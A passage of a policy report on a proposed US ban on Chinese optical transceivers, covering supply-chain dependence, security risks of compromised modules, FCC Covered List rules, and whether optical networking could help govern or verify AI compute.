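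*What Washington risks by tightening tech curbs on China?* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, argues that new American restrictions would hold back American AI because the two countries' supply chains are so intertwined. The newspaper has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but American companies have told the White House much the same.

Others regard any such dependence as unacceptable. An opinion article in RealClearDefense (2025) calls for keeping Chinese component makers, and companies with Chinese investors or partners, out of critical infrastructure. It argues that trusted suppliers will appear once buyers can no longer choose Chinese ones. That is probably true of transceivers in the long run, since American firms left the business over low profits and margins are now high. But the article does not address the years before those suppliers are ready,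 when a ban would cause much of the damage that its supporters fear from Beijing.

Mutual dependence has probably helped prevent a complete cut-off of modules or DSPs, which would be very expensive for both sides. It did not prevent the InP licensing, which did China little harm but still led an American chief executive to go to Beijing to ask for help. Dependence therefore protects better against a complete cut-off than against slow permits and selective refusals.

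Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a report for the research firm Rhodium Group, propose a middle course in which the United States and its allies combine their demand so that suppliers outside China can reach a competitive scale, and threaten a joint response if China restricts critical materials. China's dependence on foreign markets would give that threat some force. A coalition could be especially useful in optics, because Japanese firms make many of the lasers and wafers and Taiwan makes the DSPs. Building the extra capacity would take years, though, and the allies would have to agree to share the cost of any retaliation.

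A reserve of InP wafers would help sooner. A reserve equal to six months of AXT's sales outside China would cost less than $100 million at recent prices. Stockpiling six months' worth of Chinese firms' modules could cost up to $9 billion, and the modules would soon be out of date. But AXT is rationing wafers to all its customers, so for now building a reserve would leave laser makers with fewer wafers.

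## The case for barring Chinese transceivers, and its cost

Other reasons to depend less on Chinese transceivers are stronger than the fear of spying. A compromised module could shut down a link but would be a poor tool for stealing data, and there is no publicly documented case of China using one for either purpose. An immediate ban would leave millions of Chinese modules in service and slow the construction of new clusters. A ban that started with 3.2T modules, which should reach volume production around 2028, would be much less disruptive because other suppliers would have time to expand.

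### The plan so far

The Trump administration has wavered over restricting Chinese data-centre equipment. By February 2026 it had shelved restrictions on sales of such equipment ahead of a summit with Xi Jinping (Alper, *Democrats take aim at Trump for shelving China tech measures*). On 4 August, Reuters' *Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say* (2026) reported that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese transceiver models. *Trump's China crackdown could target AI data center gear* (Hendel and Desrochers, 2026) cited three industry officials who described similar deliberations. Innolight responded that the FCC had issued no such document, according to TechNode's *Chinese optical-module makers respond to reported US restrictions on imports* (2026).

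On 13 August the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group, asked the FCC not to restrict transceivers. Within weeks of the August report, Microsoft and other companies met White House officials to oppose a ban, according to *EXCLUSIVE-Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data center tech* (2026), another Reuters story. AsiaOne reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, CoreWeave and Cisco also took part, and that executives said complying could take up to a decade. In September, members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill to keep Chinese transceivers out of sensitive federal systems. In October, Morgan Stanley told clients that the administration was considering a ban on 3.2T modules, and two people familiar with the discussions confirmed to Reuters that this threshold was an option.

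On 18 November Reuters reported that the plan was going ahead, though officials could still shelve it. Pressure for a tougher China policy had grown, partly because of new attention to the smuggling of Nvidia chips. A White House official would not discuss the measure but credited earlier FCC bans with billions of dollars in investment in American factories.

The House Select Committee on China wants the FCC to act, arguing that a company on the Pentagon's 1260H list of Chinese military companies "should not be wiring America's data centers". In October 2025, Stephen Feinberg, the deputy secretary of war, recommended adding Innolight and Eoptolink to that list, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. The Pentagon has since added Innolight. The listing does not stop private companies from buying Innolight's modules. A 2023 law bars the Pentagon from signing contracts with listed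 companies from June 2026 and, with some exceptions, from buying their products through other suppliers from June 2027.

### What a compromised module could do

Supporters of a ban fear that Beijing could use modules to steal data, install malware or disrupt data centres. Each module contains a microcontroller, a small computer that runs the module maker's firmware. It controls the laser, checks the temperature and answers queries from the switch over a slow management connection. The data normally bypasses the microcontroller and passes through the DSP, a chip that in most fast modules comes from Marvell or Broadcom. To read the traffic, a Chinese module maker would have to add a hidden chip or tamper with the DSP's software.

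Getting the data out would be harder still. Cignal AI points out that a transceiver has no storage and no management connection of its own to the outside world, and sees "no bona fide security risk". The module's management connection to the switch typically carries about a megabit a second. At that speed the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B, which fill 810 gigabytes, would take 75 days to reach the switch and would still be inside the data centre. A module could instead insert extra packets into the data stream, but they would have to get through the operator's switches and firewalls to leave.

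Cignal AI slightly overstates its case, because transceivers that copy traffic have existed. Around 2010, JDS Uniphase sold modules with a built-in chip that copied selected packets and sent them over the same network to a monitoring system. Those modules ran at 1 gigabit a second. Inspecting traffic at 800 gigabits a second would require a much more powerful chip, and a buyer might notice the extra heat and power use.

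Encryption prevents most theft of this kind. With MACsec, a standard for encrypting Ethernet links, the switch or network card encrypts the data before the module receives it. The module can still detect how much data is passing and between which devices, but it cannot read the contents, and the receiving end rejects anything the module has altered. Cignal AI says hyperscalers specify MACsec in many cases. MACsec does not cover InfiniBand networks or protect against a module that does the encrypting itself.

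Malware would have to take a less direct route, through the data a module returns when a switch reads its temperature or firmware version. A malicious module could return data designed to exploit a flaw in the switch's software, much as a malicious USB stick can attack a laptop. A compromised switch would be more serious than a compromised module, because a switch handles many links and has a management network. But the attacker would need to know of a suitable flaw, and the switch maker could fix the flaw once someone noticed it.

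Disruption is the most plausible danger, and encryption does not prevent it. Firmware could turn off a module's laser at a set time or in response to a signal. One glitching transceiver slowed OpenAI's 50,000-GPU job by a quarter, so thousands failing together would stop a cluster. If the firmware also damaged the lasers, the operator of Cisco's largest design could need up to 442,368 new modules, and China would probably not be selling any. Buyers would soon find the cause, so Beijing could expect to do this only once and would have reason to save it for a war or something close to one.

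The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) argues that a hostile manufacturer could hide functions in a chip that would be very hard to detect or remove, but none of its examples involves an optical transceiver. They include a laboratory demonstration of a malicious circuit hidden in a processor, flaws in Samsung's phone modems, and AcidRain, malware that wiped satellite modems in Europe in 2022. The attackers behind AcidRain got in through the satellite operator's management network and did not need to tamper with the hardware.

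### How the risk compares with others in a data centre

Chinese state hackers have broken into many American networks without using Chinese hardware. The US Justice Department found that one group, Volt Typhoon, hid its activity behind hundreds of hijacked routers, most of them old Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received security updates. Stolen passwords, unpatched software and disloyal employees are easier ways into a data centre than a modified transceiver.

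Other hardware also gives an attacker more control than a transceiver does. Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small computer that lets staff restart the server or reinstall its software remotely. It has its own network connection and nearly complete control of the machine, so a spy who could tamper with either the controller or a transceiver would almost always choose the controller.

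Transceivers stand out mainly because two companies, Innolight and Eoptolink, have 60% of the market for 800G and above, so one hidden flaw could affect many American data centres at once. David Feith and Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the FCC that the risks from components are especially serious in data centres. Another commenter, Chris McGuire, argued that firmware in a component runs below the operating system, where an intrusion lasts longer and is harder to find.

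The risk of theft therefore seems small compared with other risks, while mass disruption is unlikely but would be serious. Even a small risk may be worth removing if doing so is inexpensive, so the case for a ban depends largely on what it would achieve and cost.

### How the Covered List works

The FCC would probably impose the ban through its Covered List of equipment and services that the government considers an unacceptable security risk. The FCC can add to the list only after Congress, the Commerce Department or another part of the government with national security expertise determines that equipment or a service poses such a risk. The FCC must then act on that determination.

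By law, the equipment must also be able to redirect or reveal users' data, allow someone to disrupt a network remotely, or pose some other unacceptable risk to national security. A transceiver might not meet either of the first two criteria, but the third is very broad. The FCC notes that recent determinations have relied on worries about supply dependence as well as direct threats to communications. The government could therefore list transceivers without showing that any module is compromised.

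Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone can import or sell them in the United States, and equipment on the list cannot get it. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) explains that models already authorised can stay on sale, but any new model or variant needs its own authorisation.

The first list, in 2021, named five Chinese companies, including Huawei and ZTE. Since December 2025 the FCC has also listed whole categories of foreign-made products (Badgi, 2026). It started with drones, then added consumer routers in March 2026 and power inverters and advanced robots in July. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours broad bans, attributes the drone ban partly to China's efforts to undermine American drone makers and partly to fears of spying and sabotage (FDD, 2026).

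Companies can ask the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security for a conditional approval, which exempts particular products, often for a limited time. Netgear and Adtran received approvals for some of their routers only 22 days after the FCC listed the category.

The government has also had to correct several listings. It exempted some drones within about two weeks and changed its definition of power inverters in less than a month. Correcting a transceiver listing would be more disruptive, because a cloud company needs many months to qualify a new supplier and may begin that work as soon as it hears of a ban.

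### A Chinese company's module made in Thailand

Suppose Innolight designs a new 800G module in Suzhou and assembles it in Thailand with a Marvell DSP. Whether Americans could buy it would depend on how the government worded the listing.

| Wording | Innolight's module from Thailand | Other companies affected |
|---|---|---|
| Produced by Innolight or its affiliates | Barred under any brand name | Switch and server makers that build in its parts |
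| Produced in China | Possibly allowed | Western firms with factories in China, such as Coherent |
| Produced in any foreign country | Barred without a conditional approval | Nearly every module maker, including Fabrinet, which does most of its manufacturing in Thailand |

The FCC can treat a company as having "produced" a device if the company designed, developed, manufactured or assembled it, and one device can have several producers. A module that Innolight builds and Cisco sells under the Cisco name would therefore still count as Innolight's, as would one from TeraHop, Innolight's overseas subsidiary.

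How the FCC determines where a module is produced is less clear. The Chinese news site Guancha, in *不少对美“光模块禁令”的解读，混淆了一些概念* (2026), points out that the FCC does not simply apply the customs rule that a product comes from wherever it was last substantially changed. The FCC might also consider where engineers designed the module and who controls its firmware, so moving only final assembly to Thailand might not be enough to avoid a ban.

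A ban on all foreign modules could include some made in the United States. For the recent categories, a product counts as domestic only if it is made in the United States and American components account for more than 65% of its component cost. Chips account for over half the material cost of a fast module, and TSMC makes the most advanced DSPs in Taiwan. A module assembled in Texas could therefore fail the 65% test, unless it qualified as a standard commercial product, which is exempt from that test.

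Reports differ on which wording the government prefers. According to Guancha, the August Reuters report described a plan to restrict all new foreign modules and then exempt many non-Chinese suppliers. Cignal AI read the same report as pointing to a ban on named companies. I-Connect007 reported that TrendForce considered it too early to call the plan a comprehensive ban, because the government had not defined "new" or "Chinese" or said whether there would be a transition period.

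### What the 2026 component rules reach

In July 2026 the FCC adopted an order, FCC 26-50, that extends the Covered List to components. Before then, Huawei could not get authorisation for a new switch, but another company could for a switch that contained a Huawei chip. The new rule closes this gap for what the FCC calls logic-bearing hardware, which includes any part that uses digital techniques and timing signals above 9,000 cycles a second. A fast transceiver easily fits this definition, and even a linear module without a DSP fits because it has a microcontroller.

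The rule took effect in September but does not affect Innolight or Eoptolink, because it covers only components from companies already on the Covered List. *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs* (Lee and Cheng, 2026) reached the same conclusion that month. The order mentions transceivers mainly because Feith, Sobolik and McGuire named them in their comments. The FCC considered covering components from any company under the jurisdiction of a foreign adversary, which would have included every Chinese module maker, but it found too little support and left the question open.

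If the government named Innolight on the Covered List, the component rule would also block authorisation of any new switch with an Innolight optical engine inside. That would shut Innolight's near-packaged optics out of new American equipment. It is less clear whether a plug-in module that the customer inserts later would count as part of the switch. Listing all foreign-made transceivers would not trigger the component rule, which applies only to companies that the list identifies.

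The FCC said the rule's costs would be modest because it affects only a small part of the market. That reasoning would not apply to a rule covering components from Innolight, which had a third of the data-centre optics market in early 2026.

The FCC is considering further rules. It published the proposals in the Federal Register in August (FCC, 2026), with comment deadlines in September (Lerman Senter, *FCC Changes Equipment Authorization Rules*, 2026). One would ban all components, including software, from listed companies. Another would make manufacturers disclose who made each component and where, though it might cover only critical parts such as semiconductors and transceivers. Disclosure would be useful even without a ban, because there is little public information on how many Chinese modules American data centres contain.

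### Whether barring only new models would reduce the risk

A ban on new models would do little to protect existing clusters, because their modules would stay in place and operators could keep buying models that were already authorised. It would also do little for clusters that mix old Chinese modules with new ones from elsewhere, since a large training job would stop if even a tenth of the links to its GPUs failed at once. The ban would mainly protect new clusters with no Chinese modules. Operators could build some of those now if they thought the risk justified the expense.

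The ban could make installed modules less safe. Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Consumer-Grade Routers Made Outside the United States* explains that FCC rules prohibit changes to equipment on the Covered List, including firmware updates. The FCC had to waive this rule so that owners of older routers could still get security fixes, and has since extended the waiver to 2029. Owners of installed transceivers would need a similar waiver.

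Enforcement might also be difficult. Makers of ordinary digital equipment can often declare themselves that it meets FCC rules, without registering it. If module makers use this procedure, as they probably do, the FCC has no complete list of existing models for checking a claim that a model is old, though it has proposed a register.

But older models might not stay legal for long. At the end of 2025 the FCC gained a procedure for stopping imports and sales of equipment it had already authorised (FCC, 2025). In June 2026 it extended its ban on Huawei and ZTE to older models (Li, 2026). It has also proposed to end imports of some foreign drones it had approved earlier (Pillsbury, 2026). If it later did the same to transceivers, the ban would reduce the risk faster but cost much more.

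The best security argument for acting now is that removing equipment later is expensive, though transceivers are much easier to remove than the Huawei equipment that small American telecoms companies had installed widely. Congress first provided about $1.9 billion to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment and later raised the total to nearly $5 billion, and officials who favour a ban want to avoid repeating that experience. A technician can replace a transceiver in seconds, and operators buy new ones with each generation of GPUs anyway. The factories that make transceivers, however, would be hard to replace.

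### What an early ban would cost

John Miller of ITI told Reuters that a ban could nearly halt data centre construction, because companies would have AI chips and no way to connect them. That would be fair for a sudden cut-off, but it exaggerates the effect of a ban on new models, since operators could still buy the 800G and 1.6T modules on sale today.

Those models would not last indefinitely, though. Cignal AI expects many revisions to 1.6T modules and another round of cost reductions at 800G, and thinks the FCC would certainly treat the revised versions as new. Module makers also change parts when a laser or chip is scarce. If Innolight were on the Covered List, it would need a full new certification for any change and could not get one. Parts shortages caused this problem with routers, and in May and June 2026 the FCC granted one-year waivers for hardware changes.

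Replacing all Chinese modules would probably take two to four years, much less than the decade the executives mentioned. A decade would be more plausible if the rule also covered every Chinese part inside other companies' modules, or required operators to remove everything already installed.

Delay would matter more than higher prices. If a cluster loses its value evenly over five years, each idle month wastes 1.7% of its cost. Transceivers make up about 9% of that cost, so a delay of five and a half months would be as expensive as doubling their price. Counterpoint argues that American cloud companies would bear most of the burden (Stanciuc 2026, *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says*). Companies without long-term supply agreements would suffer most.

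American suppliers would gain less from a ban than one might expect. Shares in Coherent and Lumentum rose only 2.2% and 1.5% on news that the ban was going ahead. Both companies have already sold much of their future output, so a ban would raise their prices more than their sales volumes. Cignal AI expects contract manufacturers such as Fabrinet to benefit most, but only if they invest heavily and trust Washington not to reverse the policy six months later.

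China might also retaliate, most likely by restricting exports of indium phosphide. The Chinese embassy accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" and said Beijing would defend its companies.

Cignal AI doubted in August that the ban would last. It noted that the administration had exempted transceivers from tariffs in 2025 and had already shelved one set of restrictions. After the November reports, a ban looks more likely than it did then, though probably a narrower one. The courts might narrow it further. In 2024 a federal appeals court left most of an earlier FCC ban in place but rejected one of its definitions as "unjustifiably broad".

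### Narrower tools

Several other policies would address part of the problem at a lower cost.

| Tool | Effect on spying and sabotage | Effect on dependence | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on government purchases | Protect sensitive federal systems | Small | Leave commercial AI clusters exposed |
| Encryption in the switch or network card | Prevents most theft but not disruption | None | Does not work on every network |
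| Inspection | Can find widespread tampering | None | Can miss a few altered modules |
| Subsidies or guaranteed purchases | Indirect | Large after two to four years | Suppliers may build too much capacity |
| Stockpiles | Help with recovery if the modules are not Chinese | Cover a few months | Modules soon go out of date |
| A ban starting at 3.2T | Small at first | Grows from about 2029 | Leaves older modules on sale |

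The September bill, for example, would limit government purchases. Federal systems hold some of the most sensitive data but use a small share of the world's modules, so non-Chinese suppliers could probably serve them without delaying commercial clusters. A cloud company that sells to the government could reserve its non-Chinese modules for the buildings used for government work.

Inspection has a mixed record. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Britain to examine its equipment. Huawei owned and paid for the centre, and British intelligence supervised its work. By 2019 the centre's oversight board could offer only limited assurance, because inspectors kept finding careless engineering. They found no sign of deliberate Chinese interference. A transceiver has far less software than a mobile network, so inspectors could examine it more thoroughly. Operators could also refuse any firmware update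 they had not tested and approved themselves.

How well inspection works depends on how many modules an attacker has altered. If 1% of a large batch were altered, testing 300 modules at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one altered module, provided the test could recognise the change. If only ten modules in 100,000 were altered, inspectors would need to test about 26,000 for the same chance. Sampling could therefore detect an attempt to sabotage a cluster, which requires many altered modules. It would probably miss spying, which might require only one, but encryption protects against that. Together, inspection and encryption would deal with much of the security risk without barring any supplier.

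Neither would reduce dependence, because that requires new factories. Innolight and Eoptolink probably ship about 3.7 million modules a month. If 60% go to American buyers, the new factories would have to make about 2.2 million a month to replace them. AOI, the Texas module maker, invested $565.5 million in one quarter while working to add 450,000 a month. At that rate, the new factories would cost about $2.8 billion. The true figure is probably higher, because one quarter's spending is unlikely to cover AOI's whole expansion. Even so, it would be a small sum for Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google, which together made $165 billion of capital investments in a single quarter.

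Incentives are therefore a bigger obstacle than money. Suppliers are reluctant to build factories they might not be able to fill, and each buyer would rather let its competitors pay for spare capacity. A government guarantee to buy some of the output, or to cover losses if demand fell, would help with both problems and might cost nothing if demand stayed strong.

An American manufacturer could save time by licensing a Chinese design and making it in the United States under its own control, instead of developing a new module. The FCC has asked whether a product should be exempt from the "produced by" rule if an American company has sole control of its design and firmware, blocks updates from anyone else, and has independent experts check its security. Such an exemption would let American factories use Chinese designs while removing Chinese access to the finished module.

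### The 3.2T threshold

A ban limited to 3.2T modules would give suppliers time to prepare. Morgan Stanley expects production to increase from 2028 and installation to become widespread in 2029. Cignal AI expects production to begin in 2028. If the FCC announced the ban at the end of 2026, other companies would have at least a year before production began and at least two years before installation became widespread.

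They would also have fewer modules to replace. If 3.2T sales grow as 1.6T sales have, buyers worldwide will want around 10 million in the second year of volume production. If Chinese firms would otherwise have made 70% of these, other companies would need to produce an extra 580,000 a month, which is less than the total capacity AOI alone plans to have. American buyers would need only part of that. A company developing a 3.2T module must build new production lines and go through qualification with or without a ban, so the switch would add less work than it would for a module already in use.

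The threshold would do little to reduce dependence before about 2029, and buyers could delay its effects further by using two Chinese 1.6T modules in place of one 3.2T module. The 2.4T coherent module that Google is developing, with Innolight among its suppliers, would fall below the limit. The FCC would also have to decide whether near-packaged optics count as transceivers. If they do not, Innolight could lose the market for 3.2T plug-in modules and still sell the parts that replace them.

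The threshold will work only if suppliers believe it will last. A company that starts building a factory in 2027 needs the ban to be in force in 2029, after the next presidential election, and this administration has dropped similar restrictions once before to improve relations with Beijing. A date set by Congress would be harder to reverse than an FCC listing. Long-term orders from cloud companies would reassure suppliers even more, because that revenue wouldn't depend on what Washington decided.

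## Whether optical networking could be a lever for governing compute

Compute governance means overseeing or steering AI development through the hardware it needs. Optical modules would be a poor tool for limiting how much computing anyone can assemble, because operators can use fewer modules per GPU and train models with less communication between GPUs. They would be more useful for checking a cooperative operator's claims about a cluster. Limits on the links between groups of chips could help verify an international agreement, but these limits depend more on inspectors and rack design than on who makes the modules.

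### The properties that make AI chips governable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) argues that governments can regulate AI through its chips because chips are detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and come from a concentrated supply chain. Data and algorithms are harder to regulate because people can copy them at almost no cost. Optical modules are also physical goods, but they meet most of these criteria less well than chips do.

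| Property | AI chips | Optical modules |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High: a large cluster needs a huge building and a great deal of power | Low: small, and about 4% of a cluster's power |
| Excludable | High: the owner can cut off any user | Medium: a maker can refuse to sell but has no control afterwards |
| Quantifiable | High: chips have known speeds | Medium: easy to count, but the number per GPU varies |
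| Concentrated supply | High: TSMC, ASML and Nvidia each dominate a stage | High at 800G and above, but mostly Chinese |

The 350,000 modules for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would take up about 10 cubic metres without packaging, a third of a small shipping container. The GPUs would fill nearly 1,400 racks, at 72 per rack. A smuggler could move the modules much more easily than the GPUs, and the modules would not show up in satellite images.

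Excluding someone from using AI chips is easy partly because most developers rent them, and a cloud company can end a customer's access in minutes. Transceivers, however, are sold rather than rented, and a module can pass through several resellers after it leaves the factory and before it is installed.

The supply of optical modules is less concentrated than the supply of chips. Two Chinese companies, Innolight and Eoptolink, have 60% of the market for the fastest modules, while Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPUs above 90% and name ASML of the Netherlands as the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Those machines took decades to develop, whereas other companies could probably replace the Chinese module makers in two to four years.

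### Estimating a cluster from its module orders

Sastry and colleagues suggest that networking equipment could help governments estimate how much computing power someone has. Suppose a regulator learns that a company has received 600,000 fast modules for one site. The number of GPUs those modules could connect depends on the network.

| Network | Modules per GPU | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco's design, including networks for storage and users | 7.3 | 82,000 |
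| Three layers, one module per port | 6.0 | 100,000 |
| Three layers, two ports per switch module | 3.5 | 171,000 |
| Two layers, two ports per switch module | 2.5 | 240,000 |
| Three layers, the first copper | 2.0 | 300,000 |
| Three layers, co-packaged optics in the switches | 1.0 | 600,000 |

Leaving out co-packaged optics, a middle estimate is about 160,000 GPUs, and the true number could be half or nearly double that. The range in computing power is wider, because a GB300 GPU does roughly two and a half times as much arithmetic per second as an H100. The number of GPUs could also be much lower if the company was stockpiling modules or planned to send some elsewhere.

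More detailed records would narrow the range. Module speed suggests which GPU a cluster uses, since H100 clusters generally have 400-gigabit ports and GB300 clusters 800-gigabit ones. Knowing which modules are for network cards would help even more. Cisco's largest design has exactly one of these per GPU. In many Nvidia systems, network-card modules have a flat top, while modules for air-cooled switches have cooling fins. A regulator who could separate the two kinds could count the GPUs almost directly, unless the operator used copper for the first link.

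Power is usually a better guide to computing capacity. An eight-GPU H100 server draws 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 per GPU, and Patel and colleagues' figures for a GB300 cluster work out to 2.2 kilowatts per GPU with everything included. A 435-megawatt site could therefore hold 200,000 GB300s or at most about 340,000 H100s, which would match the computing capacity of about 136,000 GB300s. For these two chips, a site's power indicates its computing capacity to within a factor of about 1.5. Outsiders can also estimate a site's power from its substations and cooling equipment, without seeing anyone's orders.

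Module orders are better suited to confirming a declaration. If a company declared 100,000 GPUs at a site and took delivery of 900,000 modules, it would have nine per GPU, more than any published design needs, and a regulator would have good reason to ask why. But a company could declare 100,000 GPUs on a three-layer network, order the expected 600,000 modules, and actually connect 300,000 GPUs using copper in the first layer and fewer modules on the switches. An inspector with a map of the network would catch this quickly. Once the design is known, spares are a small source of error, since replacements probably add less than 1% a year.

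For now, China's government is better placed than any other to make such estimates. Innolight and Eoptolink know what each American customer has ordered and when it wants delivery, and Chinese law requires companies to help the state's intelligence services. The delivery address may be a contractor's factory, so the orders would reveal more about a customer's total plans than about any one site.

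### Bandwidth thresholds

The United States has already tried to regulate AI chips by how fast they communicate. In October 2022 it restricted exports to China of chips that met thresholds for both processing power and data transfer. The data transfer threshold was 600 gigabytes a second, counting both directions and all of a chip's connections except those to memory. Nvidia's A100 reached exactly that speed on its links to other GPUs.

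Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same processing power but links of 400 gigabytes a second. It later made the H800, a version of the H100 with links cut from 900 gigabytes a second to 400. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train DeepSeek-V3, a strong model with 671 billion parameters released in December 2024. The limit on link speed made this training less efficient but did not prevent it. DeepSeek's engineers coped partly by sending each token to experts on no more than four servers. They also set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage communication.

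In October 2023 the US government dropped the data-transfer threshold and relied on processing power and processing power per unit of chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had much less processing power than the H100 but the same interconnect bandwidth of 900 gigabytes per second. In April 2025 the government restricted bandwidth again, telling Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth. The government allowed H20 sales to resume a few months later.

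The 2022 threshold mainly affected scale-up links, which are copper. Counted the same way, a 400-gigabit network card adds only 100 gigabytes a second, so an A800 could have an ordinary optical scale-out network and stay under the limit. A threshold for modules would be even easier to get around. If the United States restricted 800G modules, a buyer could replace each one with two 400G modules, though this would cost more and use more power and switch ports.

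President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used bandwidth to help decide which clusters their owners had to report. A cluster counted if it could perform more than 10^20 operations a second, had links of more than 100 gigabits a second, and was in a single data centre. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but newer cluster designs would have weakened its definition even if it had stayed in force. OpenAI and Microsoft split each GPU's 800-gigabit connection into as many as eight 100-gigabit ports, so a lawyer could argue that no single link exceeds the threshold. A company that trained across several sites could also argue that it had no single cluster to report.

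*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes an international body that would set thresholds for chips, including interconnect speed, and revise them as technology changes. Frequent revision would help keep the thresholds current, but enforcing them would remain difficult. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls assume governments can detect smuggling through third countries and stop buyers from combining many weaker chips, but don't themselves provide either ability. Combining weaker chips requires a large network, so control over networking equipment would be most useful for preventing this.

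Switches would be a better target than modules. A three-layer network for 100,000 GPUs has about 3,900 switches with 128 ports each, compared with 350,000 modules. Switches are bigger, run more software and could report what they are connected to. American companies such as Broadcom and Nvidia also design many of the fastest switch chips, and TSMC makes them.

A limit on ports per switch would not cap the size of a cluster. Cutting the number from 128 to 64 lowers the maximum for a three-tier network from about 524,000 GPUs to 65,536, but adding a fourth tier raises it to about 2.1 million. The port limit would make large networks slower and more expensive. To cap their size, a government would have to limit how many switches each operator could have and check that operators complied.

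### Verifying limits on links between groups of chips

Several researchers have proposed network limits as a way for rival countries to check that neither is secretly training a very large model. Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues at the RAND Corporation suggested one version in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), in which each chip would belong to a fixed set and refuse fast connections with any chip outside it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses a similar function, which could also prove how a cluster is configured. Both ideas require chips that can identify each other securely and resist tampering, but neither requires changes to the modules between the chips.

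*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) develops an approach that needs fewer changes to the chips. Operators would divide a data centre into pods of, for example, 128 GPUs. Links inside a pod would run at full speed, while links between pods would be too slow for the pods to train a model together, though they could still serve users.

Optical networking could be a lever for governing compute because training moves far more data than inference. In Scher and Thiergart's example, training Llama 3.1 405B with ordinary data parallelism requires each pod to send and receive a correction for every parameter after each batch of text. At two bytes per correction, that is about 812 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. For inference, a pod mostly needs to receive text. They estimate that 128 GPUs could read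 40,000 tokens a second at 17 bits each, or 85 kilobytes a second. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth.

Better training methods narrow the gap between the bandwidth needed for training and for inference. Scher and Thiergart assume that developers could send a hundredth as much data a hundredth as often, which would reduce the bandwidth needed for training to 13 megabytes a second. They propose a limit of 125 kilobytes (one megabit) a second, which would make even this kind of training about 100 times slower but leave just enough bandwidth for inference.

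Pipeline parallelism, in which each pod handles some of the model's layers, would not easily get around the limit. For a model designed to need little communication, one megabit a second would carry the intermediate results for about 12 tokens a second. Even if developers compressed those results a hundredfold, training on a trillion tokens would take about 25 years.

The limit also creates a practical problem, because loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch that occasionally allows fast transfers, such as once every 48 hours. A cheating operator could use that window to combine the pods' training results. But each pod would have taken nearly 28,000 training steps since the last window, and the original DiLoCo experiments tested no more than 2,000 steps between exchanges.

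Inspectors would have to confirm that no other link existed. An 800G module can carry a day's allowance in about a tenth of a second, so a single hidden fibre would defeat the limit. Scher and Thiergart propose inspections, continuous monitoring and a metal enclosure around each pod to block radio signals. Current racks are easier to check, because copper joins all 72 GPUs in a GB300 rack and any fibre leaving it is easy to see. Optical scale-up networks, which suppliers expect to sell in volume from 2027, would join several racks at full speed and make the boundary harder to check.

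Another approach is to record some of the traffic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes network taps that would save random samples of the data entering and leaving AI chips, so that a verifier could compare them with the work the operator had declared. Taps between chips in a server would capture the most but would be very difficult to install. It would be easier to tap the links between servers or racks, because an optical splitter can divert part of the light in a fibre to a recorder, but these taps would not record anything that happens inside a rack. Splitting off half the light would also weaken the signal by 3 decibels, on links that already lose 4 to 6.

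If the switch or network card encrypts traffic to protect it from a compromised module, samples recorded from a tap are useless unless the operator shares the keys. A verifier would also need somewhere secure to examine the samples, since they could contain a company's model or its users' conversations.

Modules could in theory enforce limits, since their firmware can turn off the laser. A regulator could require modules to shut down unless someone renewed a licence. Every module would then have the remote off-switch that supporters of a ban on Chinese transceivers fear, and the operator could replace the module with an unlicensed one.

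### Training over slow links

*Agora* (2026), which proposes a method for training over the internet, lists a fast network with a fixed layout among the basic assumptions of ordinary large-scale training. Any policy that relies on optical links depends on that assumption, which developers have been weakening in two ways. Large companies can spread one training run over several data centres, and volunteers can pool their computers over the internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats these as separate problems for regulators.

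| Training | Model | Hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's two-site test | 340 billion parameters | 3,072 GPUs in data centres about 1,000 km apart | Over 96% of the speed at one site |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, April 2026 | Up to 9 billion | Eight groups of Google's TPUs | Similar quality with about a hundredth of the bandwidth |
| Covenant-72B, March 2026 | 72 billion | Up to 20 contributors at a time, each with at least eight B200 GPUs | Similar to Llama 2 70B on most tests |
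| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | Up to 112 H100s | GPUs computing 82% of the time |

Nvidia's test shows that distance alone is not a serious obstacle for a company with its own fibre. *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, by the research group Epoch AI, models a much larger 10-gigawatt example with about 3.7 million GPUs at a dozen sites. Nobody has built anything like it. Such training would be fairly easy to observe, since each site would still be very large and the links between them would need dedicated fibre and coherent transceivers.

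*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, describes a training method in which each group of processors keeps working when another fails or falls behind. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, splitting them into eight groups kept the cluster productive 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could drop failed chips. The real experiments used thousands of chips, so the result for a million is less certain. Google's main aim was reliability, so companies have a commercial reason to adopt these methods even if nobody restricts their networks.

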